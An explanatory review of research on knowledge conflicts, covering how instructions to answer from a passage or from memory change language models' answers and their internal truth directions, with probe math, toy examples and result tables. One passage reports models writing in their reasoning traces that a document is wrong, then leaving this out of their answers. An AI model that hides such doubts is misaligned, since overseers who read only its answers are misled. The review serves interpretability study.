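# Instructions to answer from the passage or from world knowledge, and what they do to a language model's internal representation of truth

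## Passages, instructions and truth directions

A large language model can answer a factual question from what it learned in training, which is stored in its weights, or from text in the prompt. The two sources usually agree. When the text contradicts what the model learned, researchers call this a knowledge conflict. The prompt's writer can try to settle the conflict by instructing the model to answer from the text, to answer from its own knowledge, or to report what the text's author thinks. Such an instruction often changes the answer, but it may or may not change how the model internally represents truth. Researchers can train simple classifiers, called truth probes, to separate true statements from false ones using only the model's internal activity. It is an open question whether an instruction about sources changes that internal separation too, or only the step that turns it into an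 answer.

### One tower, three instructions

Suppose the prompt contains the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome", followed by the question "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" The false claim that the tower is in Rome is a familiar example in research on editing facts inside models, including *Long-form evaluation of model editing* (2024).

The model's memory answer is the one it gives with no passage in the prompt, here "Paris". The passage answer is the one the passage supports, here "Rome". Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, write the two as a(q, ε) and a(q, c), where q is the question, c the passage and ε an empty text. A memory answer is wrong if the model learned the wrong city, so experimenters often keep only the questions that the model answers correctly without a passage.

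The prompt also includes one of three source instructions. The passage instruction is "Only listen to the context", and the own-knowledge instruction is "Ignore the context". Both come from Minder and colleagues, whose example places Paris in England.

*Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models* (2023) introduces the opinion framing, which attributes the passage to a narrator and asks what the narrator thinks. For example: "Bob said, 'The Eiffel Tower is in Rome.' Where is the Eiffel Tower in Bob's opinion?" Zhou, Zhang and colleagues reason that people can answer a factual question from memory, but have to listen to Bob to know what Bob thinks. A milder variant in the same paper adds "based on the given text" to the question. The evaluation library *Know Or Not* (2025) includes a prompt modelled on the opinion framing.

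The opinion framing also removes the contradiction. Bob can think that the tower is in Rome while it stands in Paris, so "Rome" is the correct answer to the question about Bob. Under the passage instruction, the question is still about the tower, and "Rome" is correct only relative to the passage. A model could give the same answer to both prompts while representing them quite differently internally.

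Without an instruction about which source to use, models tend to answer from the passage rather than from world knowledge. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), four of five models followed a single contradicting passage in 94 to 100% of cases.

### Reading truth from activations

Current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. At every token, each layer takes the current vector, combines it with information from earlier tokens and adds the result to the vector. This running total is the residual stream, and its value at a given token and layer is an activation. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that appears in many of these experiments, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. The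 model predicts the next token from the last layer's vector, so earlier layers can hold information that never reaches the answer.

Information flows only forward through the text. The activation at the full stop of a statement can reflect the statement and everything before it, including any passage or instruction. An instruction that comes after the statement cannot affect that activation, so the order of the prompt limits what an experiment can find.

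The usual recipe for a truth probe goes back to Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*. The experimenter collects simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", labels each one true or false, runs them through the model and saves the activation at the final full stop. A classifier then learns to predict the labels from the activations. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use a typical version. Let h be the activation of a statement and m the average activation over the training statements. The probe computes

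P(true) = σ(w · (h − m)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The dot stands for multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Logistic regression, the fitting procedure, adjusts the weight vector w until the probabilities match the labels as well as possible. Since w has as many entries as h, it is itself a direction in the space of activations, called the truth direction. The probe score of a statement, w · (h − m), measures how far the statement lies along this direction, and is positive on the true side and negative on the false side. A simpler method, also from Marks and Tegmark, finds a truth direction without fitting by subtracting the average activation of false statements from that of true ones.

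The standard measure of success is AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random true statement higher than a random false one. It depends only on the order of the scores. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one.

A flexible enough classifier might find a pattern in the activations that the model never learned. To test this, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, replaced Llama-3.1-8B's trained weights with random ones. Their four kinds of probe then reached AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58, against 1.0 on the trained model, so the direction comes from training. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) offer one explanation in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, where they reproduced the effect in a one-layer toy transformer. In their training data, true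 statements appear near other true statements and false ones near other false ones, so separating the two helps the model predict what comes next. If real models learn the direction for a similar reason, it helps them predict text, and it is not obvious that it should still track truth in the world after a passage that falsely places a tower in Rome.

Truth can mean agreement with the world, which Bao and colleagues call factuality, or agreement with the text provided, which they call contextual truthfulness. If a passage places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the statement "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" is contextually truthful but not factual. Linear probes can also detect agreement with a text. In *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025), probes on Gemma-2-9B separated content supported by the passage from hallucinated content in news summaries with an F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false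 alarms, at best 1) of 0.98. With the same model, the score was only 0.70 on a set of synthetic contradictions.

An experimenter can test how an instruction affects a truth direction with either a transferred probe or a refitted probe. The experimenter trains a transferred probe, which some papers call frozen, under one prompt and applies it unchanged under another. To get a refitted probe, the experimenter trains a new one on activations from the new prompt. A study's findings can depend on which probe it uses.

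### Four possible changes, in invented numbers

A toy model with three made-up numbers per activation is enough to show the difference. The first number represents truth in the world, the second represents truth according to the passage, and the third represents the instruction.

Under the own-knowledge instruction, "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris", which is true in the world but false according to the passage, has the activation (2, −1, 0). "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" has (−2, 1, 0). The passage has no bearing on Madrid, so "Madrid is in Spain" has (2, 0, 0) and "Madrid is in Peru" has (−2, 0, 0). A probe trained on many statements like the two about Madrid finds the unit-length direction (1, 0, 0), so its score for a statement is the first coordinate of the activation.

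To produce an answer, the toy model compares the two statements about the tower. It picks the city whose statement has the higher first coordinate if the third coordinate is near zero, and the one with the higher second coordinate if the third is large. The own-knowledge instruction therefore gives "Paris".

When the passage instruction replaces the world-knowledge instruction, the answer becomes "Rome". The table shows four internal changes that could accompany this change of answer. In each row, the refitted probe is trained under the passage instruction on statements like the one about Madrid, labelled by whether they are true in the world.

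| What changes | Activation, "in Paris" | Activation, "in Rome" | Transferred probe: Paris, Rome | Refitted probe: direction | Refitted probe: Paris, Rome | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point (own-knowledge instruction) | (2, −1, 0) | (−2, 1, 0) | +2, −2 | (1, 0, 0) | +2, −2 | Paris |
| Answer only | (2, −1, 5) | (−2, 1, 5) | +2, −2 | (1, 0, 0) | +2, −2 | Rome |
| Place along the direction | (−2, −1, 5) | (2, 1, 5) | −2, +2 | (1, 0, 0) | −2, +2 | Rome |
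| The direction itself | (0, −1, 7) | (0, 1, 3) | 0, 0 | (0, 0, 1) | +2, −2 | Rome |
| Common shift | (−1, −1, 5) | (−5, 1, 5) | −1, −5 | (1, 0, 0) | +2, −2 | Rome |

When only the answer changes, the instruction affects only the third coordinate, and both probes give the same scores as before. The model still separates Paris from Rome as it did under the own-knowledge instruction, but the answer step now uses the other coordinate.

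A change in a statement's position along the truth direction is more serious. "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" has moved to the true side of the boundary, which has not changed. The Madrid statements have not moved, so the refitted probe finds the same direction as before and, like the transferred probe, classifies the Rome statement as true. AUROC for the two Eiffel Tower statements falls from 1 to 0.

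If the truth direction turns by 90 degrees, the model still separates true from false, but the transferred probe gives zero for both statements. An experimenter using only that probe might conclude that the model had lost the distinction. A refitted probe recovers it, and the cosine similarity between the two probes' weight vectors is 0. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. After a partial turn to a cosine of 0.6, an angle of about 53 degrees, the transferred probe would score the statements at +1.2 and −1.2 and still rank them correctly. A low cosine between separately fitted probes therefore does not prove that the old probe has stopped working. Real activations are noisy, so a partial turn may or may not cause ranking errors, and the only way to find out is to apply the old probe.

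The common shift is the easiest of the four to misread. Here the instruction moves every statement three units towards the false side. The transferred probe now classifies both "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "Madrid is in Spain" as false, and accuracy on a balanced set drops to 50%. AUROC stays at 1 because the statements are still ranked in the same order. Subtracting the new average activation from each statement's activation restores the old scores, and training the refitted probe includes this step.

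The answer is "Rome" in all four cases, so an experimenter can't tell them apart from the answer alone. A refitted probe alone is little better, because its scores are +2 and −2 in three of the four cases. Reporting only its AUROC would miss both the turn and the shift. The transferred probe gives a different pair of scores in every case, but the zeros it produces after a turn look the same as zeros from a model that has lost the distinction. The most informative experiments use both probes and compare their directions.

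Real changes are mixed, and they include one that the table omits, in which the gap between true and false stretches or shrinks. Stretching alone would turn probe scores of +2 and −2 into, say, +3 and −3, which makes the probe more confident but doesn't change the ranking. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured stretching and turning separately. For each statement, they subtracted the activation that leads to a false completion from the one that leads to a true completion, once with a passage in the prompt and once without. They then compared the lengths of the two difference vectors and measured the angle between them. Passages that contradicted the model's memory turned the vector more than passages that agreed with it.

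The two kinds of probe can perform very differently. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, had Llama-3.1-8B report a secret bit truthfully to allies and falsely to rivals, and trained truth probes only on the conversations with allies. For one wording of the prompt, the transferred probe reached an AUROC of 0.986 on the rival conversations and the refitted probe 0.080, on the same trials. With allies, the true bit and the required answer are always the same, so the labels could not determine which one a probe would track. Likewise, if the passage about the tower also mentions, correctly, that it is made of iron, a probe trained only on statements like that cannot distinguish truth in the world from truth according to the passage.

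### Three views, and why the answer matters

Researchers' findings point towards three views of what a source instruction does:

- On the selection view, the instruction only decides which source the answer comes from, and the representation of truth stays as it was.
- On the view that the representation changes, the instruction alters where statements fall along the truth direction, or turns the direction.
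- On the coexistence view, the model holds several representations of truth at once, such as truth in the world and truth according to the passage, and the prompt affects which of them the answer follows.

Each view has some evidence, from different kinds of experiment. Minder and colleagues found a single direction in one layer that controls whether a model follows the passage or its memory, as one would expect if the instruction works as a selector. However, they did not train a truth probe. Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" in front of plain statements. Probes refitted under that prompt found directions with low cosine similarity to the original ones across much of the network, which suggests that the instruction changes the representation. But their prompts contained no passages, so there was no conflict between passage and memory to resolve. Bao and colleagues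 trained probes on bare factual statements and found that these also worked on questions about a supplied text. One direction may serve both kinds of truth, or the supplied texts may have been mostly accurate, in which case truth according to the text and truth about the world would rarely differ.

The selection and coexistence views are compatible. The "answer only" row of the table fits both, because the model can hold two truth coordinates at once while the instruction determines which one it uses to answer. The views still imply different results for probes. If instructions only select, a probe for truth in the world should give the same scores under all three source instructions. If the representation changes, a transferred probe should lose accuracy, invert or drift when the instruction changes. If several truths coexist, the result should depend on the labels in the probe's training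 data, and two probes both called "truth probes" could disagree about Rome.

The issue matters most when nobody has labels. Much of the interest in truth probes comes from a research problem called eliciting latent knowledge, which is finding out what a model has learned about a question that its human overseers cannot check. Anyone can see that a score of +2 for "Rome" is wrong about the Eiffel Tower's real location, and look for the cause. But when no one can check the answer, the same score could mean that the model's training supports the statement or only that a document in the prompt does.

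Methods that use no labels have the same problem. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) looks for a direction that puts a statement and its negation on opposite sides. "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" and "The Eiffel Tower is not in Rome" have opposite truth values both in the world and according to the passage. A direction that tracks truth in the world and one that tracks truth according to the passage therefore both meet the requirement, but they classify statements in opposite ways where the passage contradicts the facts. If an instruction can also change which direction is easier to find, a score from such a method can be interpreted only if the passage and instruction in the prompt are reported with it.

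## How the instructions change a model's answers

A source instruction has a large and easily measured effect on a model's answers, but the effect is uneven. Some models ignore a passage when the prompt tells them to, while others mostly don't, and the same model can follow an instruction with one kind of passage and fail to follow it with another.

### Putting the passage in a speaker's mouth

The opinion framing came out of a practical problem. A model that extracts information from documents should report what is in them, but GPT-3.5 often answered from memory. Zhou and colleagues looked for wordings that would prevent this, and compared five prompts:

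- The base prompt is just the passage and the question.
- The attributed prompt adds "based on the given text" to the question.
- The instructed prompt opens with a command such as "read the given information and answer the corresponding question". A language model wrote the candidate commands, and an automatic search kept the one that worked best.
- The opinion prompt is the opinion framing, with Bob as the speaker.
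- The combined prompt uses both Bob and a command.

To create conflicts, they took passages from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries with Wikipedia text that answers them, and replaced the correct answer with a random name of the same type. In one altered passage, Bosco headlines the 2017 Super Bowl halftime show instead of Lady Gaga. They tested text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model, and Llama-2-7B-chat, and kept only the questions that each model answered correctly without a passage. This left 2,773 questions for text-davinci-003.

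Let p_s be the share of responses that contain the substituted name (the passage answer) and p_o the share that contain the original one (the memory answer). The memorization ratio is

M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s).

A model that always follows the passage has a ratio of 0. The ratio excludes responses that contain neither name. The table gives the results in percent for prompts without solved examples.

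| Prompt | GPT-3.5: passage answer | GPT-3.5: memory answer | GPT-3.5: ratio | Llama-2: passage answer | Llama-2: memory answer | Llama-2: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 59.0 | 32.1 | 35.2 | 50.8 | 40.9 | 44.6 |
| Attributed | 71.9 | 14.4 | 16.6 | 66.2 | 23.8 | 26.4 |
| Instructed | 74.2 | 16.0 | 17.7 | 77.7 | 19.7 | 20.2 |
| Opinion | 79.4 | 9.8 | 11.0 | 74.6 | 14.6 | 16.4 |
| Combined | 79.1 | 7.9 | 9.1 | 77.8 | 13.9 | 15.1 |

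Framing the text as Bob's opinion helps, but a plain instruction achieves most of the same gain. On GPT-3.5, the opinion prompt lowers the ratio by 24.2 points, while the words "based on the given text" lower it by 18.6. The opinion framing helped even less in a second task, where the model had to name the relation between two people or things in a text. The opinion prompt lowered GPT-3.5's ratio only from 22.5% to 20.5%, while the plain instruction lowered it to 17.1%.

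Solved examples had a bigger effect than any wording. Zhou and colleagues put up to 16 of them before the question, each with an altered passage and the answer that the passage supports. GPT-3.5's ratio fell to 7.0% under the base prompt and 3.0% under the combined prompt. Examples with unaltered passages raised the base ratio to 53.3%, perhaps because a model can answer ordinary Wikipedia questions without using the passage.

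If Zhou and colleagues are right that a model can't get Bob's opinion from memory, it should also answer "I don't know" more often when his words don't contain the answer, and GPT-3.5 did. On multiple-choice news questions with irrelevant passages, it correctly chose "I don't know" 30.6% of the time under the base prompt and 83.3% under the opinion prompt. The opinion framing did less well in a later test with GPT-4o. *Know Or Not* deleted from a knowledge base the entry that answered each question, then retrieved the most similar remaining entries. GPT-4o declined to answer 60.7% of the time when the prompt told it to rely strictly on the context, but only 38.4% of the time under the opinion framing. This doesn't refute the 2023 result, because missing answers are a different problem from contradictory ones, but it suggests that a direct command may now work better than the opinion framing.

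The opinion framing changes the question. "Lady Gaga" is a correct answer to the base prompt, which asks about the halftime show, but a wrong answer when the prompt asks for Bob's opinion. The memorization ratio counts it as a failure under both prompts, so part of the improvement in the table comes from asking an easier question. Adding "based on the given text" has the same effect, because it turns a question about the show into one about a document.

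### Opposite instructions on the same questions

None of the five prompts asks the model to answer from memory. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* compares the passage and own-knowledge instructions more directly, though it leaves out the opinion framing. For each of 100 questions from PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity, its author gave five models the same false sentence under both instructions. Practically every answer followed the false sentence under the passage instruction ("Based ONLY on the following document"), but the models differed sharply under the own-knowledge instruction.

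The paper's overall percentages don't match its breakdown by how well known the subject is, but the two agree exactly for all five models if the overall percentages leave out answers that matched neither source. On that reading, the counts under the own-knowledge instruction are as follows.

| Model | Passage answer | Memory answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5 | 77 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5 | 61 | 34 |
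| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 45 | 49 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 41 | 40 | 19 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 63 | 26 | 11 |

The three closed models nearly always avoided the false sentence, but Gemini answered from memory on fewer than half of the questions. The test design probably explains some of this shortfall. The paper does not describe limiting the questions to facts the models know, and on the larger set of 450 questions the models answered only 40 to 62% correctly with no passage. The automatic scoring could also miss short surnames.

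Fame also mattered, because an instruction to use its own knowledge is easier for a model to follow when it knows more about the subject. DeepSeek gave the passage's answer for 76.5% of the least-viewed subjects on Wikipedia and 39.4% of the most-viewed ones. For Llama, the figures were 55.9% and 27.3%.

The wording of the own-knowledge instruction is a more serious problem. It includes a warning that the document "may contain errors", while the passage instruction has no matching warning about the model's memory. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) includes a similarly unequal pair. The own-knowledge prompt contains a statement that the passage "contains misleading information", followed by an instruction to ignore it, while the passage prompt contains only an instruction to ignore the model's memory. Such a warning adds a claim about the passage's truth to the instruction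 about which source to use, so if a probe score changed under that prompt, the warning could be the cause.

Despite these faults, the experiment shows that an instruction can greatly change a model's answers. Telling Claude to answer from its own knowledge reduced the rate at which it followed the false sentence to about 5%. When the same author gave no source instruction but had Claude commit to its own answer before seeing the false sentence, the rate fell only from 99.1% to 85.1%.

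### Plausible and implausible passages

A single false sentence is a limited test. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) used longer passages and varied how believable they were. They first asked each model, in several wordings, whether a given answer to a question was correct. They kept the question only if the model consistently accepted one answer and rejected the alternative. They treated the accepted answer as the model's memory answer, whether or not it was right.

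Each question came with one of several kinds of passage. An agreeing passage supports the memory answer. A plausible contradiction is a real passage that supports a different answer, and an implausible contradiction is a passage that GPT-4o rewrote to defy common sense. For example, if the question is about the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, the plausible passage might attribute them to the planet's gravity and the implausible one to a dance party.

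The passage instruction described the model as a system that "strictly answers questions based only on the given context". The own-knowledge instruction told the model to "ignore everything given to you" and answer from its own belief. The model chose each answer from four options. The table shows how often, in percent, the open models chose the answer the instruction called for.

| Model | Passage instruction: agreeing | Plausible | Implausible | Own-knowledge instruction: agreeing | Plausible | Implausible |
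|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 65.3 | 28.5 | 38.2 | 62.6 | 18.4 | 51.4 |
| OLMo2-7B | 56.8 | 48.9 | 55.1 | 55.7 | 11.9 | 31.2 |
| OLMo2-13B | 25.9 | 16.0 | 4.8 | 57.5 | 31.6 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.8 | 47.2 | 42.6 | 82.8 | 48.5 | 62.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 87.4 | 70.2 | 41.6 | 76.7 | 25.7 | 48.4 |

Which instruction is harder to follow can depend on how plausible the contradiction is. With plausible contradictions, Qwen2.5-14B followed the passage instruction far more often than the own-knowledge instruction (70.2% vs. 25.7%), but with implausible ones it followed the own-knowledge instruction more often. Mistral-7B's order also reversed. All five open models resisted implausible passages better than plausible ones when told to answer from their own knowledge.

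GPT-5.2, the one closed model in the study, did the same. Under the own-knowledge instruction, it scored 89.2% with agreeing passages, 33.7% with plausible contradictions and 71.8% with implausible ones. Its score also fell under the passage instruction, by about 31 points from agreeing to implausible passages.

That result is very different from GPT-5.5's, which gave the passage's answer 5 times in 100. The newer model may be better at ignoring text, but the two tests also differ in almost every other way. Sun and colleagues used real passages, offered a list of options and gave no warning about errors. Their result is the safer guide to how a model will behave in a retrieval system, where text that contradicts the model will usually look credible.

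Adding arguments to the passage increases its influence. When the plausible passage also explained why its answer was right, Qwen2.5-14B's score rose to 85.5% under the passage instruction and fell to 4.1% under the own-knowledge instruction. Guessing among four options would give about 25%, so the passage had led the model away from its memory answer almost every time, rather than just confusing it.

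When the passage agrees with world knowledge, both instructions lead to the same answer, so scores with agreeing passages are a useful check on the others. OLMo2-13B scored only 25.9% on these under the passage instruction, so its low scores with contradicting passages are weak evidence of how it handles conflict. Each model also had its own set of questions, from 177 for OLMo2-7B to 7,250 for GPT-5.2, so comparisons between models are rough.

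Stronger wording did not reliably improve the models' scores. Sun and colleagues tried three strengths of instruction on two of the models, from "Try to answer based on" to "You MUST strictly and exclusively use". Mistral-7B's score under the own-knowledge instruction with plausible contradictions stayed between 15 and 23%. OLMo2-7B got worse with the strongest wording, and its average over all tasks fell from about 45 to 31%. Sun and colleagues conclude that the pattern across passages holds at every strength. Their figures for Mistral support this for the own-knowledge instruction, so those results seem more reliable than the ones for the passage instruction. Under the passage instruction, Mistral did better with plausible contradictions than with agreeing passages (57.5 against 44.8% at medium strength), the reverse of the main experiment.

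Models also sometimes fail to follow the passage instruction when they grade another model's work. In one case, a prompt told GPT-4o to check an answer against a reference without fact-checking it. The question was whether one can treat a toothache at home. The reference answer was "Yes", and the response agreed but recommended sandpaper and motor oil. GPT-4o marked it incorrect because the advice was dangerous, which was sensible but clearly violated the instruction.

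### Whether the model mentions the conflict

A score for the final answer doesn't show whether the response contains any sign of a conflict between the passage and the model's knowledge. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough*, looked for such signs in five recent models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They didn't tell the models which source to use, so their results describe the models' default behavior. They used only questions that every model reliably answered correctly without a passage, then added a document arguing for a wrong answer. In one medical case, a stab wound has caused blood to collect around the heart. The correct treatment is to drain that blood, but the document recommends draining the chest cavity.

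The models had to write a short justification before choosing an option. They usually chose the document's answer on most of the question sets, but mostly rejected it on FaithEval, an existing benchmark with more blatant falsehoods. They flagged the conflict in only about a third of all responses. They were misled most often on psychology questions, where they also flagged the fewest conflicts.

In all five models, responses that mentioned the conflict between the document and the model's memory were much more likely to keep the answer from memory. The most common failure was silent adoption, Luo and colleagues' term for following the document without comment. In flagged adoption, most visible in Gemini and Qwen, the response notes the contradiction but follows the document anyway.

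Gemini and the two open models mentioned the conflict considerably more often in their reasoning traces (the text a model writes before its answer) than in their justifications. Claude mentioned it more often in its justifications. A model can therefore write in its trace that the document is wrong and then leave this out of its answer, so an experimenter who reads only the answer would miss it.

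Luo and colleagues also embedded the documents in realistic requests, such as updating a hospital protocol. Plausibility again made a large difference, with the models flagging nearly all of the least plausible documents and about a quarter of the most plausible ones. These rates are approximate because another language model judged what counted as a flag, and it sometimes found one in responses to accurate documents.

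### Obedience fits all three views

When the instruction changed, GPT-5.5 switched from the passage answer to the memory answer on roughly three quarters of the PopQA questions. All three views can explain this, just as all four internal changes in the toy model lead to "Rome".

Answers that disobey the instruction are no easier to interpret. DeepSeek V3 gave 63 passage answers when instructed to use its own knowledge. The instruction may have failed to switch the source, or it may have worked after the passage had already changed what the model represented as true, so that its "own knowledge" included the false sentence. Flagged adoption suggests more strongly that two truths coexist in the model, because both claims appear in the response, but a written remark that a document contradicts the textbooks doesn't show how the model's activations separate true from false. To determine that,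 an experimenter needs probe scores from both the answers that obeyed the instruction and those that disobeyed it.

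## The view that instructions only select the source of the answer

On the selection view, the model can get at both "Paris" and "Rome", and the instruction only decides which one comes out.

Models sometimes compute answers that they don't give. The logit lens treats the activation at a middle layer as if it came from the last layer, to show which word the model would predict if it stopped there. *CoRect* (2026) applied this technique to questions that a model got wrong, and found the correct answer inside the model for over 56% of them. For one question about the episodes of a television series, the middle layers favored the correct "111", but the model answered "5". *CoRect* acknowledges that some of these changes in ranking between layers may be ordinary steps of reasoning. Still, answers seem to exist here before the model commits to one, as a selection mechanism requires.

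### Searching for the switch

Minder and colleagues looked for the selector itself. They reasoned that to follow either instruction, a model must get an answer from memory, get an answer from the passage, and choose between them. To isolate the choice, they wrote pairs of prompts that share a passage, such as "The capital of France is London", and a question. One prompt has the instruction "Ignore the context" and the other "Only listen to the context", so the correct answers are "Paris" and "London" respectively. The main set of passages consists of paragraphs that a language model wrote in support of false facts, such as Tehran being the capital of Madagascar.

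Their measure, pair accuracy, gives credit only if the model gets both prompts right:

PairAcc = (1/|S|) Σ 1[answer under "only listen" = a(q, c)] · 1[answer under "ignore" = a(q, ε)].

The sum runs over the question and passage pairs in the test set S, and 1[·] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A model that always follows the passage answers half of the prompts correctly but has a pair accuracy of 0.

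They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 2,048 examples so that it could do the task reliably. They then used activation patching, copying activations from the model's run on one prompt into its run on another and checking whether the answer changed. They copied only the outputs of attention, the part of each layer that brings in information from earlier tokens, and only at the last token of the prompt. Copying these outputs in layers 12 to 16 was enough to change the answer from "London" to "Paris" or the reverse.

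Layers 12 to 16 could carry either the instruction or the chosen answer. To find out which, Minder and colleagues decoded the activation after each layer into a word. When they patched from the "only listen" prompt into the "ignore" prompt, the passage answer, "London", had a low probability until after layer 24. So the patch can't have worked by delivering that word in layers 12 to 16.

Further patches located the answers. When both prompts contain "Ignore the context" but one question is about Italy and the other about France, only the memory answer differs. When both contain "Only listen to the context" but one passage names Rome and the other London, only the passage answer differs. Patching could not carry over either answer effectively unless it included layer 24. Minder and colleagues propose that the model has encoded the choice of source by layer 16, and that layer 24 then loads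 the answer from that source.

The order is less clear for the answer from memory, because part of that answer arrives through attention in layers 13 to 18, which overlap with the layers that carry the instruction. A patch from the "ignore" prompt might therefore copy some of "Paris" along with the instruction, so patching alone does not show that the instruction only selects the source.

### One direction with two settings

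Better evidence comes from an edit too small to carry an answer. Minder and colleagues looked for a single direction u, of length 1, in the residual stream after layer 16. The matrix P = uuᵀ picks out the part of an activation that lies along u, and I − P keeps the rest. If h_s is the activation from the source prompt and h_t the one from the target prompt, which has the opposite instruction, the patched activation is

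h̃_t = (I − P)h_t + Ph_s.

Patching replaces the target run's position along u with the source run's and leaves everything else about the target run the same. In an invented example where the position is −5 under "ignore" and +4 under "only listen", patching the "only listen" value into the "ignore" run adds 9u to the activation.

The experimenters froze the model's weights and adjusted u to minimize the loss

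J(P) = −(1/N) Σ log p̃(a_s | t; P, s),

where the sum runs over N pairs and p̃ is the probability that the patched model gives to a_s, the correct answer for the source prompt. The loss is small when a patched model that has the "only listen" instruction in its prompt confidently says "Paris". The resulting direction is the intent subspace.

They then removed the instruction from the prompt and set the position along u to a fixed number, +6 for the passage and −6 for memory. The steered model reached a pair accuracy of 83%, compared with 95% with written instructions. Steering along the same direction gave 73% in the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had no fine-tuning on the task, and this was much higher than its accuracy with written instructions. In the base model, which has no training in following instructions, steering gave 0% without solved examples. With ten solved examples in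 the prompt, the steered base model was more accurate than the steered fine-tuned one.

This is a good argument for a switch because the values are fixed. The number −6 is the same for a question about France and a question about Tehran, so it cannot contain the answer to either, and the rest of the network must supply it. But this does not show that the model holds both answers at once. Layer 24 may retrieve only the answer that the switch selects, in which case the other is available but never computed at the last token.

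Minder and colleagues also measured how far apart the two written instructions place a model along u. Across several versions of Llama, this distance correlated with pair accuracy at 0.908, and versions that obeyed badly had nearly the same value under both instructions. A model that keeps repeating the passage after an own-knowledge instruction may therefore have a working mechanism for choosing the source that the instruction fails to trigger. The same procedure found similar directions in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral-7B, with correlations above 0.87.

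The switch works better when the passage states the answer outright, as in "(5+1)/2 = 7", than when it changes only one step, as in "5+1 = 8", and the model has to calculate the rest. *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution* (2025) repeated the procedure to try to make a model rely less on its expectations about likely answers. The steering had a minimal effect, and other steering strengths only lowered accuracy. Expectations about what usually comes next may differ from stored facts, so this result is stronger evidence against a general-purpose switch than against one for conflicting facts.

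Individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up attention, are even less reliable candidates for a switch between sources. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites earlier work in which heads that promoted the passage answer and heads that promoted the memory answer swapped roles when the conflict changed slightly. This is a problem for any account in which each component always serves the same source, but less of a problem for the intent subspace, which lies in the residual stream rather than in any one head.

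### "Definitely" and "an unverified rumor"

A prompt can also influence the choice of source without giving an instruction, by indicating how reliable a claim is. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, presented the same false claim with high or low authority. The high-authority prompt contains "The grass is definitely purple." The low-authority prompt contains "There is an unverified rumor that the grass is purple." In both, the claim is followed by a question about the color of the grass, and the experimenters count the highest-scoring of twelve colors as the model's answer. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, gave the passage's answer for 90% of the high-authority prompts and 14% of the low-authority ones.

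The experiment that attributes the claim to a rumor is the closest mechanistic experiment to the opinion framing, in which Bob makes the claim. It is cleaner in one respect, because the question in both versions is about the grass and not about the speaker. That difference also explains why attributing the claim to Bob makes the passage answer more common, while attributing it to a rumor makes that answer less common.

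Shih and colleagues derived an authority direction from prompts in which the claim is true, such as a definite statement and a rumor that the grass is green. The correct answer is "green" in both cases, so a difference in activations cannot come from choosing a different source. At each layer they averaged the activations at the last token over the high-authority prompts (μ_H) and over the low-authority prompts (μ_L), and took the difference:

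d = μ_H − μ_L, s = d / ‖d‖.

Here d is the average difference, and s is d scaled to length 1. Adding 4d at one layer in the rumor prompts raised the share of passage answers from 14% to 76%, and subtracting 3d in the definite prompts lowered it from 90% to 6%. But 4d is a much larger change than ordinary wording produces, and a change that large can affect the answers even if the unedited model makes little use of the direction.

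The more telling experiment only uses values that the model produced itself. Let z = s · h be the position of an activation along the authority direction. To give a rumor prompt the authority value of its definite twin, Shih and colleagues computed

h′_L = h_L + (z_H − z_L)s,

and they made the reverse swap in the definite prompt. This is the same operation as the patch along u, with a different way of finding the direction. Minder and colleagues trained u to flip the answer, whereas s comes from prompts that contain no conflict at all. The swap took place at eight layers in turn, and the model recomputed everything downstream after each one.

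Let p_H and p_L be the shares of passage answers before the swaps, and p_H←L and p_L←H the shares afterwards. Then

GapClosure = [(p_L←H − p_L) + (p_H − p_H←L)] / (p_H − p_L).

Suppose the shares are 0.9 and 0.1, and the swaps bring them to 0.6 and 0.4. The gap shrinks from 0.8 to 0.2, so the closure is (0.3 + 0.3) / 0.8, or 75%. At 100%, the two shares would be equal. If the authority value accounted for the whole effect, the swaps would exchange the two shares and the closure would be 200%.

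The swaps closed 68% of the gap in Qwen (95% confidence interval 61 to 75), 56% in Llama-3.1-8B (48 to 64) and 30% in OLMo-2-7B (25 to 37). These percentages are on the 200% scale, so each swap in Qwen moved behavior by about a third of the gap on average. Most of the effect of the wording must therefore reach the answer by some other route, or along directions that the swap did not change.

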